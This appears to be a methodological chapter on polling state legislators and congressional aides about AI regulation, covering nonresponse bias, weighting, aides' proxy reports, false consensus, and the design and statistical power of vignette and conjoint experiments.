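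For the state survey, the second term is √(0.9825/0.0175), or about 7.5, and σ is between 0.48 and 0.50 for true support of 50 to 65 percent. A correlation of 0.05 produces an error of 0.05 × 7.5 × 0.48, or about 18 points. The error is closer to 19 points if σ is recalculated for the lower true support this implies, about 46 percent. With a correlation of −0.05, true support would be about 80 percent.

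Even a correlation of 0.05 matters at such a low response rate. In this example, it means 2.5 percent of supporters answered and 1.1 percent of everyone else, so supporters were more than twice as likely to reply. If opinion were evenly split, the correlation could not exceed about 0.13, even if every respondent were a supporter. In a simple random sample with full response, it would typically be about 0.01 in either direction. Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. With a correlation of 0.05, an estimate from the 129 answers is about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of seven legislators.

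We don't know whether the real correlation is close to 0.05. Researchers cannot estimate it from the survey alone, because the data include only people who answered. After the 2016 presidential election, Meng calculated the correlation for voters by comparing a large survey with the official result, and found about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. A correlation that small would put the state survey off by less than 2 points. But interest in AI may affect whether legislators answer an email about AI policy much more than choice of candidate affects whether voters answer a general political survey.

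The direction of the error is also uncertain. Legislators who worry about AI have a reason to answer, but so do those who want to attract AI companies to their state or think regulation would stifle innovation. The true figure could therefore be higher than 65 percent, even if legislators with an interest in AI were more likely to answer.

### What weighting can repair

When a sample has too many people of one kind, researchers can give their answers less weight. Republicans made up 65 percent of the state survey's respondents but 54 percent of state legislators, while Democrats made up 33 percent of respondents but 45 percent of legislators. Matching the sample to the population gives each Republican a weight of 0.83 (54/65) and each Democrat a weight of 1.36 (45/33).

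Weighting by party visibly changes the result on formal government regulation, which 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoured. Excluding the few independents, support rises from 48 percent before weighting to 51 percent after it. This turns a minority into a majority, although the 3-point shift is well within the margin of error. Weighting would barely change the 65 percent who wanted to start now, because the parties did not differ significantly on that question.

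Samples from Congress have instead leaned Democratic. Democratic offices employed 43 percent of senior staff but supplied 54 percent of the respondents to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' survey. The Congressional Management Foundation's respondents were 57 percent Democrats and 35 percent Republicans. Researchers can easily correct for party because everyone's party is public.

Weighting by party cannot correct for differences among members of the same party. Suppose that in each party, legislators who favour formal regulation are twice as likely to answer as those who don't. True support would then be about 50 percent among Democrats and 23 percent among Republicans, or 36 percent overall. The weighted survey would still show 51 percent, overstating support by 15 points even though its sample matched the population on party.

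To weight responses by interest in AI, researchers would need to know how interested both the respondents and all legislators are. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, how involved they had been in AI policy, and whether they had followed the issue, met lobbyists or sponsored a bill. Researchers lack the same information about the other 7,226 legislators. Public records can fill some of this gap by showing who sponsored or voted on an AI bill. If 10% of respondents but only 1% of all legislators had sponsored one, researchers would have clear evidence of a skew and could partly correct it. But most legislators have sponsored no AI bill, and records do not show which of them read about AI every day and which ignore it.

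### Why a low response rate may do no harm

None of this proves the state survey is wrong. As *Against All Odds* notes, a low response rate causes no bias if the chance of answering is unrelated to the opinion being measured. This is the case where ρ is zero in Meng's equation.

There is evidence that this often happens, or nearly so. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, compiled 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias, and the National Academies summarise the result as very little correlation between response rate and bias. However, Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 review of 69 papers, cited in *Against All Odds*, found that surveys with lower response rates did tend to have more bias. Even if the relationship is weak on average, a particular survey may still be biased, because the bias depends on what the survey is about.

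Evidence from legislators is more encouraging. Fisher and Herrick's paper questionnaire drew almost three times the response of the internet version, yet the two groups gave similar answers, differing significantly on only one of the ten items compared, the hours legislators reported working during the session. Neither version over-represented a party. Vis and Stolwijk cite an older study by Groholt and Higley, who made an extra effort to raise response and found that it did not change the outcome they were studying.

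But comparing two versions of a survey cannot reveal a bias that both share. Both groups in Fisher and Herrick's study had too many older legislators, too many from outside the South and too many from legislatures with fewer resources. The questions compared were about legislators' districts, working hours, ambitions and view of their role, which every legislator deals with, so there is less reason to expect that opinions affected who responded than there would be in a survey devoted to AI.

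Following up with people who haven't responded doesn't always make a sample more representative. Women held 34 percent of the seats in the New Jersey legislature, but they made up 41 percent of respondents to Morgan and colleagues' survey after two emails and 44 percent after the phone calls. Women's overrepresentation had grown slightly even though the response rate had more than doubled.

Researchers can make it less likely that interest in AI affects who responds by inviting officials to a survey on several subjects, including AI. They can also phone a random sample of the officials who did not answer. If those they reach answer much as the original respondents did, that is better evidence against serious bias than a match on age, sex and party.

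### Small groups and anonymity

The state survey had only about three respondents per state, so a table of answers by state and party would often single people out. In a small poll, even a broad category can come down to one person. The 7 percent of Democrats in the Ohio poll who wanted the states to regulate AI were one legislator. A larger group doesn't keep its members' answers private if they all agree. If six Republicans on a committee take part and all six oppose licensing, anyone who learns who took part also learns how each of them answered.

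More than one legislator who refused to take part in Fisher and Herrick's survey feared that political enemies would use the answers out of context. Legislators who disagree with their party have the most to fear, and if they decline to answer, the parties will look more united than they are.

Researchers usually protect respondents by publishing results only for large groups, as Jacobson and colleagues promised to do. Quotations need similar care because their labels can identify the speaker. The Congressional Management Foundation labelled comments with the speaker's chamber, job and party, and far fewer people fit "House Committee Clerk (D)" than "House Chief of Staff (D)".

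Anonymity makes nonresponse harder to study. Jacobson and colleagues were able to take each respondent's party from administrative data only because they knew which legislator gave each response. In a fully anonymous poll, officials may speak more freely, but nobody can check whether the respondents were unusually active on AI, or whether one office answered twice. As a compromise, a separate organisation could hold the names, add broad categories for each legislator's party and record on AI bills, and delete the names before passing on the data.

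## Congressional staff as respondents and as reporters of their members' views

The people who answer polls of Congress are usually aides. A pollster can ask an aide whether they support a bill such as Hawley–Blumenthal, whether their senator supports it, and whether voters in the senator's state support it. An aide could honestly answer yes, no and yes. The first answer is the aide's own opinion. The other two are proxy reports, meaning answers about someone else's view, which can be wrong even when the aide is sincere.

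News outlets often treat an aide's answer as the member's. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* attributed that wish to "most lawmakers" based on a survey of senior staff. Roll Call's *Survey* (2020), which reported on a poll of aides about coronavirus relief, however, stated the assumption with the words "If the aides reflect their bosses".

### Members' priorities, as reported by aides

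Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, publishes a recurring poll called The Canvass. In September 2023 it asked congressional aides how important it was to "the member of Congress you work for" that Congress prioritise legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI development. According to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2023* (2023), 63 percent of the aides said it was important to their member (71 percent of Democratic aides and 55 percent of Republican aides). Another 14 percent said it was unimportant, and 23 percent answered "neither" or "I don't know".

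Punchbowl combined the answers "neither" and "I don't know," so nobody can tell how many aides didn't know how their member felt about AI legislation. Aides who answered "neither" were reporting that the member had no strong feelings about it.

The survey ran from 5 to 22 September, according to Marijuana Moment's *Just 13 Percent Of Top Capitol Hill Staffers Think Marijuana Banking Bill* (2023), which covered another of its questions. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* does not give the number of respondents on the slide with the AI result. The June 2023 survey had 146 respondents, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023), and the one the following February had 118. If about 60 aides from each party answered in September, the 16-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance.

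Canvass respondents also differ in what they are likely to know. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) gives respondents' job titles, the full wording of the questions, the dates, and the number of respondents from each party and chamber. It omits how the pollster recruited them and how many people declined. About a quarter of respondents worked in communications. A press secretary knows the member's public position on AI very well, but may know less than the legislative director about the member's doubts. The results also count aides rather than offices, so if three aides to one senator respond, that senator's view counts three times.

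Even if an aide accurately reports that AI legislation matters to a member, that reveals little about which legislation the member wants. A senator who wants licensing and a senator who mainly wants to override state AI laws could both call it important. In the same survey, only 13 percent of aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year. The aides answered two years before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill.

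### Aides' own opinions in Capitol Pulse

CNCT, a social networking app open only to people who work on Capitol Hill, runs a poll called Capitol Pulse in which aides give their own opinions. The website HillFaith writes up the results. The New Republic described CNCT's launch party as a gathering of a few dozen staffers, mostly in their twenties.

Three of these write-ups, all from HillFaith, concern AI policy. *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reported that 86 percent of aides looked first to government, not private industry, to regulate AI. In *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes*, 63 percent opposed government ownership of stakes in AI companies. In *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57 percent favoured a mix of federal and state rules, 37 percent wanted federal regulation alone, 3 percent state regulation alone and 3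 percent regulation by executive order.

None of the three write-ups gives a sample size, survey dates or how CNCT found its respondents. The survey behind the 57 percent result took place by 3 February 2026, when the Institute for Family Studies published its summary. If CNCT polls the users of its app, the sample over-represents aides who want to meet other aides, and probably junior ones. PR Newswire's *80 Percent of Hill Aides Say Keep the Senate Filibuster* (2025), a press release about another Capitol Pulse result, called the respondents "senior congressional staff", but HillFaith's breakdowns include junior policy aides.

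The published results also include no undecided answers. On equity stakes, support and opposition add up to 100 percent within each party, as do the figures for government and private industry. Either CNCT offered no "don't know" option or somebody removed those answers before calculating the percentages. Large shares of Ohio legislators chose "undecided" when they could, so some of these aides probably had no firm view either.

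Several of the totals look like plain averages of the two party figures.

| Capitol Pulse question | Democrats | Republicans | Plain average | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, not industry, should regulate AI first | 96% | 77% | 86.5% | 86% |
| Oppose government stakes in AI firms | 72% | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| Favour a federal-state mix of AI rules | 57% | 57.5% | 57.25% | 57% |
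| Keep the Senate filibuster | 77% | 82% | 79.5% | 80% |
| Social media is a "net positive" | 12% | 15% | 13.5% | 15% |

HillFaith confirms this for the first row, describing 86 percent as "the average between" the party figures. The match on equity stakes could be a coincidence, since a sample with equal numbers from each party would give the same total. The row on federal-state rules isn't evidence either way, because any mixture of 57 and 57.5 percent comes to about 57. The last row, from HillFaith's *85 Percent of Hill Aides View Social Media as ‘Net Negative’* (2025), does not fit, so the totals aren't always calculated this way.

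The share among all respondents depends on how many come from each party:

total = d × D + (1 − d) × R,

where d is the Democratic share of respondents, and D and R are the percentages within each party. A plain average sets d to one half whatever the sample looks like. On the question about who should regulate first, HillFaith also reported 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger ones. If everyone gave an age, the share among all respondents must lie between those two figures, so it cannot be 86. To reach even 88 percent, about 58 percent of the respondents would have to be Democrats.

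The party and age figures in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Staffers Are Thumbs Down on Facebook AI* are harder to reconcile. Seventy-one percent of Democratic aides and 61 percent of Republican aides disliked the use of AI to create Facebook content, as did 62 percent of aides under 30 and 45 percent of those over 30. By party, the share of all respondents who disliked it must be at least 61 percent; by age, it can be at most 62 percent. Both can be true only if nearly all the respondents were Republicans under 30, unless the age figures count a narrower set of answers.

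Averaging the parties equally is a reasonable way to estimate opinion in an almost evenly split Congress, and may be better than pooling a lopsided sample. The choice makes little difference on the question about who should regulate AI first. If Democrats were anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of the sample, the pooled share would be between 83 and 90 percent.

But "63 percent of the respondents" is then the wrong description, and an average of the two parties' results may depend heavily on a few people. Suppose 55 aides from each party answered the question about equity stakes. If they were random samples, the average would have a margin of error of about 9 points. With 100 Democrats and 10 Republicans, the margin would be about 16 points, because the ten Republicans would supply half of the result. Readers need the party counts to tell these cases apart, and The Canvass publishes them in its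 full results.

### How well aides know their constituents

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested one kind of proxy report against the facts. In August 2016, they asked 101 senior aides what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies. Aides answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

The researchers estimated actual opinion on four of the policies from a national survey of around 50,000 people. Few districts had enough respondents for a reliable local estimate, so the researchers modelled how opinion varies with people's characteristics and applied the model to each district's makeup. For the fifth policy, limits on carbon dioxide, they used existing estimates of the same kind.

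| Policy | Estimated support across constituencies | Aides' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | Every Democrat guessed too low, nearly every Republican too high |
| Higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low |
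| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low |

These errors were much larger than the uncertainty in the district estimates. Outside polls had shown the estimates on carbon dioxide to be accurate to within about 7 points, and 72 percent of the aides who answered that question were off by more than that. The aides had not misunderstood whom the question was about, either. All 18 who were interviewed afterward had taken it to mean all residents, not just the member's supporters.

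The aides had worked for their member for about five years on average and in Congress for about nine, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Close elections didn't help much. Republican aides in competitive races did better on background checks than those in safe seats, but even those who expected to win by only two points were off by about 43 points.

An aide's own opinion predicted the error in their estimate of support for all five policies. Relative to actual support, aides who agreed with a policy gave higher estimates than aides who disagreed, by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 points on gun sales. All five differences were statistically significant.

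Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups also made larger errors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and that they cannot separate a group's ideology from its ties to business with their data. The choice of policies also matters, because on four of the five, the liberal position had majority support almost everywhere and aides tended to guess too low. Anything that raised those guesses would have made them more accurate, including lobbying by liberal groups that knew nothing about the district. An aide with no information who answered 50 percent every time would also have underestimated support for background checks in every district.

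An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence that organised messages can affect these guesses. The researchers asked each aide to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied whether the writers were employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents or members of a nonprofit citizens' group. When the writers were company employees, 62 percent of aides thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for the nonprofit group. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 17 to 36 aides saw each version and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

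### False consensus among officials and politicians

False consensus is the tendency to assume that others share one's own opinion. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, looked for it among unelected political elites, such as civil servants, lobbyists and journalists, by asking them about national opinion rather than opinion in a single district. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, report the main estimate, which is that strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support by about ten points and strong opponents underestimated it by about ten. If 60 percent of Americans wanted advanced AI systems licensed, a strong supporter would typically guess 70 percent and a strong opponent 50.

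Elected politicians can also overestimate how conservative their constituents are. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 about nine issues. Politicians of both parties made this error, and Republicans accounted for much of it. False consensus alone would not produce this pattern, since it would lead Democratic politicians to overestimate how liberal their constituents were.

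If officials generally overestimate how conservative the public is, and if opposing regulation counts as the conservative position on AI, then aides will underestimate public support for AI rules whatever their own views. If aides mostly project their own opinions onto the public, those who favour AI rules will overestimate support and those who oppose them will underestimate it. The 2016 survey of senior aides found traces of both errors. Nobody has shown which matters more for AI, where conservatives disagree with one another about regulation.

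Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found that discouraging officials from projecting their own views onto voters reduced projection but did not make their estimates more accurate. Warning officials about projection is apparently not enough, because they also need good information about voters' views.

### What an aide knows about one member

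None of these studies asked aides what their own member thought and then checked with the member. A 43-point error about a district doesn't show that aides are equally wrong about their member. Most of a House district's hundreds of thousands of residents never contact the office, whereas the member talks to the aide regularly and will correct a wrong guess.

Projection also distorts staff reports less when aides and members agree. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues note that members tend to hire and keep staff who share their priorities. An aide who has never discussed AI licensing with the member and gives a personal opinion instead will often still report the member's view correctly.

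How much this matters for a poll depends on how many aides are guessing. Suppose 60 of 100 aides know their member's position on a licensing bill and report it correctly, while the other 40 give their own opinion. Half of the members in each group support the bill, but 70 percent of the guessing aides do. The poll will show 30 supporters from the first group and 28 from the second, or 58 percent instead of 50. More generally, the error is

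share of aides guessing × (support among those aides − support among their members).

If either term is close to zero, proxy reports will give nearly the right total. Aides are likely to guess more often about AI than about abortion or taxes, because many members have said little about it. Some members may never have thought about questions such as whether the government should test AI models, and so have no view for an aide to report.

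### The case for asking aides

Aides have good reasons to learn what their members want. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assume that people get ahead on Capitol Hill by earning a reputation for competence and loyalty, which is valuable even to those who leave to become lobbyists. A legislative director who recommends the wrong vote makes a visible mistake. Aides may also know things a member would not tell a pollster, such as a promise to a committee chair or a worry about a primary opponent.

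Loyalty can also distort the answer. Even in an anonymous poll, an aide who wants to protect the member may repeat the member's official position rather than report the member's private opinion.

An aide's own opinion can also be worth measuring, because aides influence what members do. After fieldwork in the 1970s, the political scientist Michael Malbin concluded that some aides faithfully acted for their members, while many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also cite Montgomery and Nyhan's later finding that members who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than expected. A member with no settled view on a technical bill about model weights and computing thresholds may well follow an aide's advice. A forecaster could then learn more from polling the aides who write the recommendations than from polling members who have not yet read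 them. Including press secretaries and app users who work on other subjects would make the poll less useful.

### Checking proxy reports

Researchers could test proxy reports directly by asking members and their aides the same question separately, but they would need to allow for agreement by chance. If 70 percent of members and 70 percent of aides support a bill, randomly matched pairs will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If members and their own aides agree 75 percent of the time, that is only about 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

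Getting enough members to take part would be difficult, so a more practical test would compare aides' answers with how their members later voted. In February 2024, aides were asked in The Canvass whether their member intended to support a bipartisan Senate bill on border security and immigration. Among Democratic aides, 69 percent said yes and 15 percent no, compared with 8 percent and 72 percent among Republican aides. Punchbowl News reported "I don't know" separately this time, at 7 percent. A pollster could compare such answers with votes if it kept a confidential record of each aide's office.

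The test would reveal more if it used AI bills that divide both parties, because an aide would have to know more than the member's party to predict the vote. By contrast, every Republican aide in the same survey said their member opposed the Biden administration's handling of the border, which anyone could have guessed from party alone. Votes also reflect bargains and pressure from leaders, so a mismatch would not always mean that the aide had misread the member.

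A cheaper check would be to ask two aides in the same office, without letting them confer. If they disagreed, either at least one was wrong or the member had no clear position. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both aides might be projecting the same opinion onto the member. Pollsters could also ask each aide for their own opinion as well as the member's, and whether the member had ever discussed the proposal with them. Projection would be a likely explanation if aides who had not discussed it gave reports that closely followed their own opinions and differed from the reports of aides who had.

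## Vignette and conjoint experiments with policymakers

Most aides in the Capitol Pulse poll that HillFaith reported wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, but Hawley and Blumenthal could not learn from that result how much support they would lose by adding a clause that overrides state AI laws. They could ask aides whether the clause would change their minds, but people often misjudge what sways them. A researcher can instead describe the bill with the clause to some aides and without it to others, and compare their answers. Political scientists call this a vignette experiment, after the short description, or vignette, in which the researcher randomly varies some details.

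### Changing one sentence

An aide might read this:

> A Republican senator has introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to let the government test those systems before release. The Department of Energy would run the tests and could fine developers who refused. States could continue to enforce their own AI laws.

In the other version, the last sentence is "States could no longer enforce their own AI laws." Everything else stays the same, including the question that follows, which might be "Would you advise your member to support this bill?"

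Each aide has two potential answers, Y(1) with the override and Y(0) without it, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. The effect of the clause on that aide is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the aide reads only one version. With random assignment, however, the difference in means

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀

estimates the average effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, describes such a difference as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

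Suppose 31 of 50 aides support the bill without the override and 24 of another 50 support it with the override. The override's estimated effect is −14 percentage points. The clause may have put off 14 percent of aides and attracted none, or put off 30 percent and attracted 16 percent. The two groups' answers are consistent with either, but a sponsor looking for votes would want to know which happened.

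The researcher can vary several features in the same experiment.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Republican senator | Democratic senator |
| Enforcing agency | Department of Energy | Department of Commerce |
| State AI laws | Stay in force | No longer enforceable |
| Recent incident | No mention | An AI agent broke into a company's network last month |

These features make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different bills. With 100 aides, only about six would read each one, but the researcher can estimate each feature's effect without comparing individual bills. About 50 aides read a version with the Energy Department and about 50 read one with the Commerce Department. The other three features are balanced between those groups on average, so the difference in support between the groups estimates the effect of the agency. The researcher can use the same 100 answers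 to estimate the effects of the other three features.

If half the aides read a sentence about a break-in and the rest, in the "no mention" condition, read nothing in its place, the groups differ in how much they read about AI as well as in what they know about the break-in. Giving the "no mention" group a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about AI companies' quarterly results, would remove the difference in how much they read.

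### Two bills side by side

An experiment that compared "Senator Hawley's bill" with "Senator Sanders's bill" would change the sponsor's party, fame and probable aims at once. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes the same problem in an earlier study of attitudes to immigration. That study changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so the researchers could not tell which of these influenced readers, or whether readers were reacting to the education or religion they associated with those details.

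Hainmueller and his co-authors recommend conjoint analysis, which market researchers have used since the early 1970s to learn what consumers want in a product. Respondents usually see a table with two options side by side, and a computer picks every feature of both at random. In one of the team's experiments, each respondent saw six pairs of presidential candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates varied in eight ways, including religion, income and military service. In another experiment, respondents chose which of two immigrants to admit, and the researchers ruled out combinations that made no sense, such as a doctor who had never been to college.

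*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the method to the public's views of AI regulation. Respondents compared two proposals, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. They chose one proposal and then rated how far they supported or opposed each. The ratings are useful because an aide who dislikes every AI bill would still have to choose one. A version for Congress could use the same layout with the four features in the table above.

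The standard result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For the override clause it is

AMCE = E[Y(override, rest) − Y(no override, rest)].

Y is 1 if the aide picks the bill and 0 if not. "Rest" stands for the bill's other features and all the features of the competing bill, and E is the average over aides and over the random draws of the rest. If the computer draws each feature independently, the estimate is again a difference in means: the share of bills with an override that aides picked, minus the share of bills without an override that they picked. If the researcher has ruled out some combinations of features, the comparison must use only combinations of the other features that can appear both with and without an override.

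An AMCE from forced choices is easy to misread because it includes pairs in which the attribute cannot affect the choice. Suppose that when exactly one of two bills overrides state law, aides choose the other bill 62 percent of the time. In half of all random pairs, however, both bills have an override or neither does. Aides would therefore choose 44 percent of all bills with an override and 56 percent of those without. The AMCE is −12 points, half the 24-point gap in pairs where only one bill has an override.

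### What the average hides

The AMCE combines how many aides prefer a feature with how much they care about it. Imagine bills that differ only in their agency and in whether they override state law. Forty of 100 aides always pick a bill with the override over one without it. The other 60 would rather keep state laws, but they care more about the agency and consider state laws only when both bills name the same one. The override makes a bill 50 percentage points more likely to be picked in the first group and 25 points less likely in the second. The AMCE is therefore 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25, or +5 points, even though most aides oppose the override.

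Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defend the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* as a meaningful summary of what voters want when candidates differ in many ways at once. The defence works for a question about whole bills, since the override in this example does make a bill more popular on average. But if these aides could vote on the override as a separate amendment, it would lose by 60 to 40. A researcher should decide in advance whether the experiment is meant to represent a choice between whole bills or a vote on a single provision.

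The average also depends on the other features in the experiment. Suppose an override lowers support for a bill by 20 points when the Commerce Department enforces the law, but has no effect when the Energy Department does. In an experiment that uses the two agencies equally often, the average drop will be 10 points. That figure would be too high for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which the Energy Department would enforce, because the correct figure is zero. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing realistic combinations more often, and Bansak and colleagues extend the theory of the AMCE to cover such designs.

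Differences between the parties can disappear in the same way. If the override raises support by 20 points among Republican aides and lowers it by 20 among Democratic aides, the average effect in an evenly split sample is zero, and a reader might conclude that nobody in Congress cares about state AI laws. Reporting each party separately avoids this problem but requires many more respondents.

### How large an effect 100 aides can reveal

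Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The smallest effect that meets both standards is roughly

2.8 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares in favour. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection. When support is near 50 percent and the groups are equal, the expression reduces to 2.8/√N, where N is the total number of participants.

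An experiment with 100 aides split into two groups can reliably detect an effect of about 28 percentage points or more. With 1,000 aides, the minimum falls to about 9 points. The 525 congressional staff in Selin and Brant's survey would be enough to detect an effect of about 12 points, and the 129 offices in Jacobson and colleagues' state survey would be enough to detect one of about 25. A single clause in an AI bill could easily have a smaller effect than any of these and still matter a great deal to the bill's sponsors.

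If the override really reduces support by 10 points, an experiment with 100 aides would detect the effect about 17 percent of the time. In a sample of that size, a difference has to reach almost 20 points to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be about double the true effect or more. A striking effect of an AI message therefore deserves more suspicion in a small experiment than in a large one.

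If none of the four features had any effect, testing all four would still carry about a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive. A common correction requires stronger evidence for each feature, which raises the smallest detectable effect with 100 aides from 28 points to about 33. An effect would have to differ by about 56 points between 50 Democratic and 50 Republican aides for the difference to be detectable.

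A poll of the entire Senate would have no sampling error, but an experiment on the entire Senate would still be imprecise. Each senator would read only one version of the vignette, so nobody would know how that senator would have responded to the other.

### More answers from each aide

One remedy is to ask each aide about several bills. If 100 aides each say yes or no to ten randomly generated bills, the researcher has 1,000 answers. They are worth somewhat less than answers from 1,000 different aides, because an aide who objects strongly to overrides will do so repeatedly. The equivalent number of independent answers is roughly

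Nk/(1 + (k − 1)V),

where k is the number of bills per aide and V is the variance of the effect from one aide to another. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, V is 0.04 and the 1,000 answers are worth about 735. The smallest detectable effect falls from 28 points to about 10.

Adding bills brings a large gain for a few more minutes of each aide's time, though busy people may stop reading carefully or give up. It also does not correct a sample that over-represents aides with a strong interest in AI.

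Another remedy is a within-person design, in which each aide judges both versions of the bill. The researcher describes the bill without the override, asks for an opinion, then adds the clause and asks again. Suppose 22 of 100 aides turn against the bill and 8 turn in favour. The effect is −14 points with a margin of error of about 10, roughly half the margin for two separate groups of 50. The researcher also learns how many aides moved in each direction, which comparing separate groups could not show. But aides can see exactly what has changed. Some may stick to their first answer to appear consistent, and others may react to the clause only because the second question drew attention to it.

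### Experiments and near-experiments with officials

For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee ran a survey experiment that gave local and state policymakers established expert findings about needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified organisms and rent control. Some of the evidence was awkward for many Republicans, such as support for needle exchanges, and some was awkward for many Democrats, such as criticism of rent control. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

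The result is encouraging for people who want to brief officials about AI, but it comes from questions on which expert findings were largely settled. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and which rules would help. An official who accepts a consensus on needle exchanges might respond differently to one side of an open dispute.

No researcher appears to have published a vignette or conjoint experiment on an AI proposal with members of Congress or their staff. The closest work is at the state level. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how legislators react to different ways of framing AI. Jacobson and colleagues combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws, but did not randomly vary how a bill was described.

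Legislators sometimes take part in such research. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (2021), cite two teams that ran foreign policy experiments with members of Israel's parliament. They argue that experiments on elites are most useful for explaining how decision-makers themselves behave, and add little when researchers can observe the behaviour directly, as with votes in the United Nations General Assembly. By that standard, experiments are well suited to AI bills that have never reached a vote, since there is no voting record.

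In January 2025, Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of what US policymakers thought about AI, Horowitz and Kahn's *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021). It used a questionnaire rather than a vignette experiment, but its results help show what an experiment could add. In October 2020, 690 local officials started the survey and 555 finished it. They rated nine uses of AI, and Horowitz and Kahn calculated net support, the share in favour minus the share against.

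| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to emergency calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 |
| General monitoring of civilians | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

Officials clearly distinguish between uses, so a question about "AI" in general would average over opposite reactions. Their reasons are harder to identify, because planning for a flood and sentencing a defendant differ in the stakes for one person, the chance to correct a mistake and how familiar the idea of using AI is. A conjoint experiment could vary these separately, for instance by comparing sentencing software whose recommendations a judge must approve with software that decides alone.

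Horowitz and Kahn also found that officials who reported using AI themselves were more supportive of many of its other uses. Using AI may have made them more supportive, but officials who already like AI are also more likely to use it, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the two explanations. To test whether access to AI tools makes legislators friendlier to the technology, a researcher could give a random half of volunteers a subscription.

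The averages for self-driving cars and autonomous surgery need particular caution. Horowitz and Kahn describe a scale from 1 (strong support) to 5 (strong opposition), yet they interpret an average of 3.14 for cars as leaning positive, which would be correct only if higher numbers meant more support.

### What aides infer from a description

Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in answers to the sentence that was changed, but respondents may have inferred more from that sentence than the researcher intended. For example, an aide who reads that a Republican introduced an AI bill may assume that the bill has light penalties and industry support. The estimated effect of the sponsor's party would then include the effect of those assumptions.

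Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) set out the missing condition in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a vignette are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about every background feature, so that

B(version 1) = B(version 2)

for each respondent, where B stands for those background beliefs. Most researchers had ignored the condition. Of the scenario-based experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed, only 14 percent showed any awareness of the problem.

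Dafoe and colleagues tested whether describing a country as a democracy changes people's other beliefs about it. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. The researchers then used placebo tests, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. These asked about ten other characteristics, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat these characteristics as results of democracy. In the simplest version of the experiment, the word "democracy" changed beliefs about all ten.

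They also compared three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a real country did not help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but left large differences on others, such as religion and oil. A third approach, which they call an embedded natural experiment, worked best. Respondents read about a fragile democracy whose president was shot. In one version the president survived and the country remained a democracy, and in the other the president died and the army took over. Since luck decided the outcome, respondents had little reason to think the two countries had been different beforehand.

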